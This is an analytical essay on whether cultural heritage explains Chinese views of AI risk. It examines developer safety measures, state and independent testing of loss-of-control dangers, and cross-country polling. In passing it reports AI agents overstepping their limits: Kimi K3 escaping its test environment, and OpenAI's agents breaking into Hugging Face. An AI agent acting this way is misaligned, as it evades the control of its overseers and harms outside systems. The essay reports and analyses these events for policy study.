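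Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to other models, so as American models get better at hacking, Moonshot can release better hacking models without breaking its rule. K3.1 Pro already outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot may also have been thinking of regulators, since it announced the restrictions about a week after the draft export controls.

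Both companies were responding to misuse. Neither measure would stop an agent from leaving its test environment, and when Reuters asked Moonshot about Kimi K3's escape, the company did not reply.

### A new department and some promises

In October ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a department with a broader remit, called "Model-Alignment & Preparedness". It is part of the company's AI research unit, Seed, and is led by Yan Lin, who reports directly to the head of Seed. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* says the department will work on keeping agents within their authority and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Chinese developers had mostly left such work to their compliance systems. According to the same report, Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China to give it a separate department.

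Some of this is reorganisation, because the existing Responsible AI team and part of the chatbot team are moving into the new department. Seed's recruitment post, quoted in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, promises long-term funding and ten new researchers to begin with, a small expense for a company of ByteDance's size. The post also says that safety now helps determine whether models can be deployed at scale. ByteDance therefore expects the department to help it sell AI. This commercial motive makes the department weak evidence of sacrifice, but it is a reason to think that ByteDance will keep the department.

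Promises are easier to make than changes in conduct. Leading developers signed voluntary commitments on AI *anquan* in December 2024, and thirteen Chinese companies signed another voluntary set, on agents, in February 2026. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework in 2025 that sets red lines for severe dangers. It is also voluntary, and neither organisation can make a company obey the red lines.

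Later tests don't suggest that the first pledge made models safe. In July 2025, seven months after developers including DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published an assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that one model posed a controllable risk, three a low risk, nine a medium risk and two a high risk. Nobody ran the same assessment before the pledge, so the pledge might still have made the models safer than they would have been.

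### What the testers measure

CAICT works under the industry ministry, which wants Chinese AI to succeed, so its unflattering findings are fairly credible. Its choice of tests is a better guide to official priorities. Its 2024 benchmark listed topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the results it published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, but later corrected himself because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. Even with those tests included, the published results did not cover "appeal for power".

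In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of the benchmark with a section on frontier safety that covers deception, self-awareness and loss of control. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks on its list, and its first results were for agents that run on personal devices. CAICT has now twice said it would measure these dangers, but it is unclear when it will publish full results.

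AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority in 2025. The think tank is almost certainly CAICT, which would explain this reluctance. The ranking is some of the best evidence against the view that China's institutions are deeply worried, because ranking dangers requires putting some below others, while an official list can simply mention them all. The ranking also fits the pattern of rules and tests better than the leaders' speeches do.

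The ranking gives little support to the cultural explanation, however. The think tank put loss of control low on its list because it considered it unlikely soon, and it made that forecast before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If its next report ranks loss of control higher, officials were waiting for evidence. If the ranking stays the same after a year of escapes, something else must be keeping the priority low, and culture would be one possible cause.

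Concordia AI tests models for the dangers CAICT has neglected. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform reports separately on misuse and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold (AI Safety in China). Such indices can rise because models become more capable, even if developers are as careful as before. Concordia also launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in method may explain part of the increase. And because Concordia promotes AI safety, it benefits when people think the subject is urgent. But the May finding matches what companies did later in the year, when Z.ai and Moonshot both focused on preventing misuse.

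Remler has the opposite interest from CAICT, because his programme at the Center for a New American Security exists to "secure America's edge" in technology. In a report the Center published in June, he assesses seven Chinese developers and says that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. He also argues that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" and serves political control.

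CAICT supports China's AI industry and Remler criticizes it, but both found weak protection against people who want to misuse Chinese models, so the weakness is probably real. CAICT's tests of coding models in 2025 showed that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Remler's broader claim about political control is less secure. It describes the binding content rules well, but it doesn't explain why Moonshot would make its own model worse at hacking.

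### Why the weights stay open

Publishing a powerful model's weights is irreversible, so it may look like the behaviour of people who aren't worried. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have expected Beijing to end the practice since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but that the releases have continued.

China has strong economic reasons to allow open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that these models help to make up for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a target to design for. They also see signs of a compromise in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. If a review blocked a release, China would be giving up some of the economic benefits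 of openness, which is the kind of action that has so far been missing. We would still need to know whether the reviewers feared an attack, a model escaping human control or the loss of a trade secret.

American companies that keep their weights private also have commercial reasons to do so, because they sell access to their models. Still, they restrict their best hacking models more than Chinese companies do. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, whereas Z.ai's limits were temporary.

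But these American models are also stronger, so it is fairer to compare companies at the same level of capability. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. The American company Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could cut off a customer who abused the model, which Z.ai could not do. This is an important difference in safety, but the companies' business models explain it without any appeal to culture.

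Outside supervision presents a similar difficulty. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and China has not proposed this. But one American company's proposal is a poor standard for judging China's government, and China does require developers of public chatbots to register their products and pass a security assessment before launch. Few people would want American companies to face the political part of that assessment, which has no American equivalent.

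### Same heritage, different conduct

Z.ai, Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek work under the same government and draw on the same heritage. In 2026 one of them delayed a release, one filtered its training data and one created a safety department. DeepSeek's agents did badly in the comparison that Remler cites, although the company has released newer models since. Yet DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have both spoken publicly about the importance of safety evaluation, according to Tsinghua CISS. Such statements therefore don't reliably predict how a company's models perform.

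Inherited values can't explain these differences, because all four companies inherited the same ones. The weak claim could still be true if culture lowers the average and companies vary around it. But the size of the variation suggests that other things matter a great deal, such as who runs a company, how it makes money and what its latest model can do.

The change at Z.ai is even harder to attribute to culture, because it happened too quickly for the company's culture to have shifted. In June it released GLM-5.2 openly, and in August it publicly delayed GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. The new model's score for exploiting software flaws had more than doubled, which fits the idea that developers become more careful when their own models become dangerous. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, where Z.ai publishes its weights, only a month before the delay. The two events were too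 close together to show whether Z.ai was reacting to its own test results or to the break-in.

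## Public opinion in China and other Confucian-heritage countries

If inherited values make Chinese people less worried about AI, the effect should be clearer among ordinary citizens than among scientists, officials or company founders. The best-known figures seem to show this effect, and they are the evidence most favourable to the cultural explanation. *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times article published in The Star in March 2026, reports that 69 percent of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

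The figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed people through online research panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, finishing just before DeepSeek released R1, so pride in that model can't explain the Chinese result.

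The polling company Ipsos (2026) found an even wider gap when it surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement or thought it likely.

| Statement | China | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | United States | 32-country average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 85 | 68 | 67 | 50 | 38 | 55 |
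| They make me excited | 83 | 61 | 74 | 47 | 33 | 51 |
| They make me nervous | 40 | 58 | 40 | 31 | 64 | 50 |
| AI will replace my current job within five years | 52 | 45 | 40 | 36 | 25 | 35 |
| AI will make my country's economy better | 77 | 39 | 39 | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| AI will make the job market better | 55 | 25 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 29 |

### What the pollsters asked

Ipsos asked mostly about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which probably made people think of chatbots and shopping apps. None of its questions mentioned extinction or loss of control, so someone who found chatbots useful but thought AI had a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe would count as an optimist.

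The KPMG question comes a little closer, because it asked people to weigh benefits against "risks". The Chinese share who saw more good than bad was 16 points lower in the KPMG survey than in the Ipsos poll, while the American share was only 3 points lower. Perhaps the word "risks" makes people in China think of more serious dangers. But the surveys were more than a year apart, and DeepSeek's success may have made people in China more optimistic in the meantime.

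Sampling is another weakness. Ipsos warns that its Chinese and Singaporean respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, and it found that people on higher incomes were the least nervous about AI and the most positive. The Chinese sample therefore probably makes the country look more optimistic than it is. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people each in China, Japan and the United States and about 500 each in Singapore and South Korea. The margins of error, roughly 3.5 and 5 points, are small compared with the gaps in the table.

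Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar warning about the KPMG study's 48,340 respondents, because online panels in emerging economies tend to attract younger, urban and better-educated people. Differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. Pew Research Center, which polls representative samples by phone or in person in most countries, included Japan and South Korea in its 2025 survey of 25 countries, but not China or Singapore.

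Some Chinese respondents also seem to have agreed with Ipsos's statements regardless of their content. In China, 79 percent agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, and 52 percent agreed that they trust AI tools and so don't check their work. At least 31 percent must have agreed with both statements, though the two nearly contradict each other. This tendency can't explain all of the Chinese results, because it would also have increased the share who said AI made them nervous, and that share was below average.

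### Polling under censorship

Censorship could distort a poll in two ways. Respondents may give answers they consider safe, or they may answer honestly but hold views shaped by years of news with the worst stories censored.

Some evidence suggests limits on what pollsters ask in China. Ipsos has no Chinese results for two of its questions, one about political advertisements made with AI and the other about the use of AI for national defence. Ipsos doesn't explain why, but both subjects are politically sensitive.

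Worry about AI is not taboo in itself, however. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a 2025 report in People's Daily in which almost 72 percent of young respondents said they were concerned about good jobs and the impact of AI. Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users that September, and nearly 80 percent feared that AI would devalue their professional skills. Respondents are unlikely to think it dangerous to admit a worry that the party's main newspaper reports. They may be more careful about saying that AI could escape the state's control.

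These polls also show that the Chinese public is not simply optimistic about AI. In the Ipsos survey, Chinese respondents were twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to replace their own job. People who work on AI policy have noticed the change in mood. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking small groups of influential Chinese experts to rank AI risks, including catastrophe. They ranked jobs sixth out of seven in early 2024 and much higher two years later.

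So Chinese people can worry a good deal about AI when they expect it to affect them. The cultural explanation then has to account for why the heritage would calm fears of catastrophe but not fears of unemployment. Song's argument about humanity's modest place in nature could explain the difference, since it concerns the status of the species rather than individual livelihoods. Her argument about accepting change doesn't explain it, because that acceptance should also make losing a job to a machine easier to bear.

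### Useful products and good news

The simplest explanation for Chinese enthusiasm is that AI has been useful to people. The Times reporters describe driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, robots in hotels and restaurants, and medical chatbots that save patients from queuing at the hospital. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. In the Ipsos survey, 90 percent of Chinese workers said AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 49 percent of American workers and 44 percent of Japanese workers. Enthusiasm may also partly explain use, since people who like AI are more willing to try it.

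The government promotes this use. Its "AI plus" plan aims for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and officials present AI as a remedy for unequal health care and an ageing workforce. Meanwhile, censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. China also has no independent trade unions, which are among the loudest critics of AI in the West.

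State control can reassure people as well as silence them. Some parents told the Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. Of the non-cultural explanations, this one bears most directly on catastrophe, because a person who trusts the state to stop a dangerous toy may also trust it to stop a dangerous superintelligence. That person would then see little to fear, even if they accepted every argument about the risk. The courts have also given workers some reassurance. In April 2026, a court in Hangzhou rejected a company's argument that it could lawfully dismiss an employee because AI did his work more cheaply.

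ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese people are also calm about AI because most of them don't work at a desk. By its rough estimate, 72 percent of Chinese workers have jobs that require physical presence, compared with 47 percent of Americans, and today's AI mainly threatens office work. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos poll, in which 52 percent expected AI to replace them, although the sample was more urban than the country as a whole.

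### Forty years of getting richer

Many Chinese people have also seen their lives improve as technology has advanced. Afra Wang, a technology writer quoted by the Times, writes that her grandmother once had to walk five hours to get a clock so that the children wouldn't be late for school. Her grandmother now has a smartphone and, by Wang's account, an online shopping addiction. Someone with that experience has good reason to expect the next invention to help as well. She is at ease with change, as Song would predict, but her own experience could explain that without the *I Ching*.

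If this explanation is right, optimism should weaken among people for whom growth has slowed. There are signs of this. Tencent's researchers found that younger respondents were more anxious about their occupations, and ChinaTalk links young people's doubts about AI to their poor prospects of living better than their parents. Young and old in China share a classical heritage, though the young may have absorbed less of it. Young people are also the most nervous about AI across the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed, so their anxiety is not specific to China.

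National memory gives people in China a different motive for embracing AI. openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* links this motive to the burning of opium by Chinese officials in 1839, which led to war with Britain and what Chinese people call the Century of Humiliation. Schoolchildren learn that foreign powers plundered China because it industrialised too slowly. On this view, China must not miss out on AI, and many people who remember poverty fear returning to it more than they fear losing human agency.

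This explanation is cultural in the broad sense, because it depends on stories that one generation passes to the next. But the stories are modern and the state selects them. The saying that sums them up, that those who fall behind get beaten, comes from a 1931 speech by Stalin that Mao later adapted. A defender of the Confucian explanation who relied on these stories would be replacing Confucian heritage with modern nationalism, which could lead people to oppose AI if they came to see it as a danger to the nation.

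### The last bus

An essay in the magazine Asterisk questions whether the enthusiasm is genuine. It traces the apparent optimism to the 1990s, when the government exposed state enterprises to the market under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million workers had lost their state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In the northeast, many of them also lost the work unit that had supplied their housing, medical care and schools, while the Pearl River Delta in the south was growing rich.

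According to the essay, the state described the reforms as historically inevitable, and workers had no means of stopping them. Because some people prospered, those who failed seemed to have only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the present opportunity will be left behind for good. People saw English as such an opportunity around 2000, and coding in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 people queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, even though the state had warned about its security.

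This affects how the polls should be read, because someone who is afraid of being left behind will also agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Fortune (2026) describes a man in roughly this position, Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu. Pay in his industry has fallen by more than half over the years, but he has found extra work helping to train an AI model to translate, so he could truthfully tell a pollster that AI benefits him.

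The Ipsos results fit this account, since Chinese respondents were unusually likely both to praise AI and to expect it to take their jobs. But so were respondents in Thailand, Malaysia, India and Indonesia. In each of those countries, at least 70 percent saw more benefits than drawbacks, and at least 56 percent thought AI would replace their job. None of these countries went through China's state-sector layoffs. The essay may describe accurately what many Chinese people feel, but people evidently can give the same answers without that history.

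Comparing regions within China would be a better test. If the layoffs taught people to embrace whatever threatens them, the mixture of praise and fear should be strongest in the northeast and weaker in the Pearl River Delta. The essay argues that the attitude has since spread to every region and class, which would make the difference harder to find.

### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Ipsos also surveyed three other Confucian-heritage societies, although it left out Taiwan and Vietnam. If the shared heritage produced optimism, their answers should resemble China's. But the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks ranged from 85 percent in China to 50 percent in Japan, and Japan was much closer to the United States than to China. Japanese respondents were no more likely than Americans to think AI would help their economy. South Koreans were excited about AI, but they were even less likely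 than Americans to expect it to improve the job market.

Respondents in India, Indonesia, Thailand and Peru, which do not have a Confucian heritage, rated the benefits of AI more highly than those in Singapore, South Korea or Japan, which share that heritage with China. Ipsos notes that excitement about AI is closely correlated with the belief that it will improve the national economy, and suggests that publics who want to change their situation are keener on AI than publics who want to protect what they have. That would explain why Peru resembles China on this question more than Japan does.

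The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) attributes the Japanese answers to a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and low use of AI, without mentioning religion or philosophy. In an OECD survey it cites, about 19 percent of Japanese employees used AI at work, the lowest share among the countries compared. Conditions in China are nearly the opposite, as incomes rose for decades, the state endorses AI and people use it every day. The same few factors could therefore explain public opinion in both countries, while Confucianism would have to explain opposite results. The foundation acknowledges that low use might also be a result of pessimism.

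The cultural explanation fits the data on nervousness better. Only 31 percent of respondents in Japan and 40 percent in both China and South Korea said AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent. Nervousness was more common in other Asian countries where AI is popular, at 63 percent in India and 61 percent in Thailand, so something particular to north-east Asia may be keeping people there calm.

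But fewer people were nervous in Israel (30 percent) than in Japan, and the figures for Poland, Germany and Brazil were all within 3 points of China's. In Singapore 58 percent were nervous, nearly as many as in the United States. Trust in the state doesn't explain Singapore's figure either, because 81 percent of people there trusted their government to regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI. With so few countries, three low figures could easily be a coincidence. Indifference may also partly explain Japan's low figure. Japan had the lowest share of people who said they understood what AI is, and in an earlier Japanese government survey many people who didn't use AI said they had no need for it.

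A defender of the Confucian explanation could reply that Japan is a poor test because Shinto and Buddhism shaped it too. That is reasonable as history, but the psychologists who think culture matters have used those two traditions to explain why Japanese people should be *fonder* of machines. Shinto might explain why the Japanese aren't nervous about AI, but it can't easily explain why they expect so little good from it. And if Japan's other traditions disqualify it, South Korea's many Christians and Singapore's Malay and Indian citizens could disqualify those countries as well. That would leave only China, where the effects of the heritage can't be separated from those of the party, the products and the years of growth.

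### A calm public and worried experts

The contrast between Chinese poll results and Chinese scientists' views suggests another defence of the weak claim. Inherited values might keep most people calm, while experts worry because their knowledge outweighs those values. Wang Hanyang, a Chinese technology writer and entrepreneur, told ChinaTalk that Chinese people who follow American investors and podcasts can't possibly represent the rest of the country, which is a reason to take the contrast seriously.

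The United States also has a gap between experts and the public, so such a gap doesn't need a Confucian cause. In Pew surveys from 2024, 73 percent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 23 percent of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 percent.

In America the public is more pessimistic about AI than the experts are, while in China the public seems more optimistic than the experts. These two gaps concern different dangers, so the contrast doesn't clearly support the weak claim. Pew asked about work and the economy, whereas the Chinese scientists warned about catastrophe. A year earlier, researchers educated in North America had given human extinction a median probability of 5 percent, so the American profession as a whole seems to combine high hopes for AI at work with some fear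 that it could kill everyone. People in China could also hold both views, so their enthusiasm for AI products doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Ordinary people may also worry less about catastrophe because they expect AI to improve slowly. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of AI experts with those of the general public, the two groups agreed on only 9 percent of the questions about what AI would be able to do. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a distant prospect has little reason to worry about it, whatever their cultural background. This could apply in China too. The openDemocracy essayist, who visited in 2026, thought the country was about a year behind the United States in both the technology and the hype, and that AGI did not feel imminent to most people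 there.

A survey could separate these causes if it asked people in several countries how likely they thought AI was to escape human control or kill most of humanity. It would also need to ask when they expected AI that powerful to exist, whether they trusted their government to contain it, and how much they already used AI. Researchers could then compare Chinese respondents with Brazilians or Germans who gave the same answers to those other questions. If the Chinese respondents were still less worried, that would support the weak claim in a way that answers about products and services can't.
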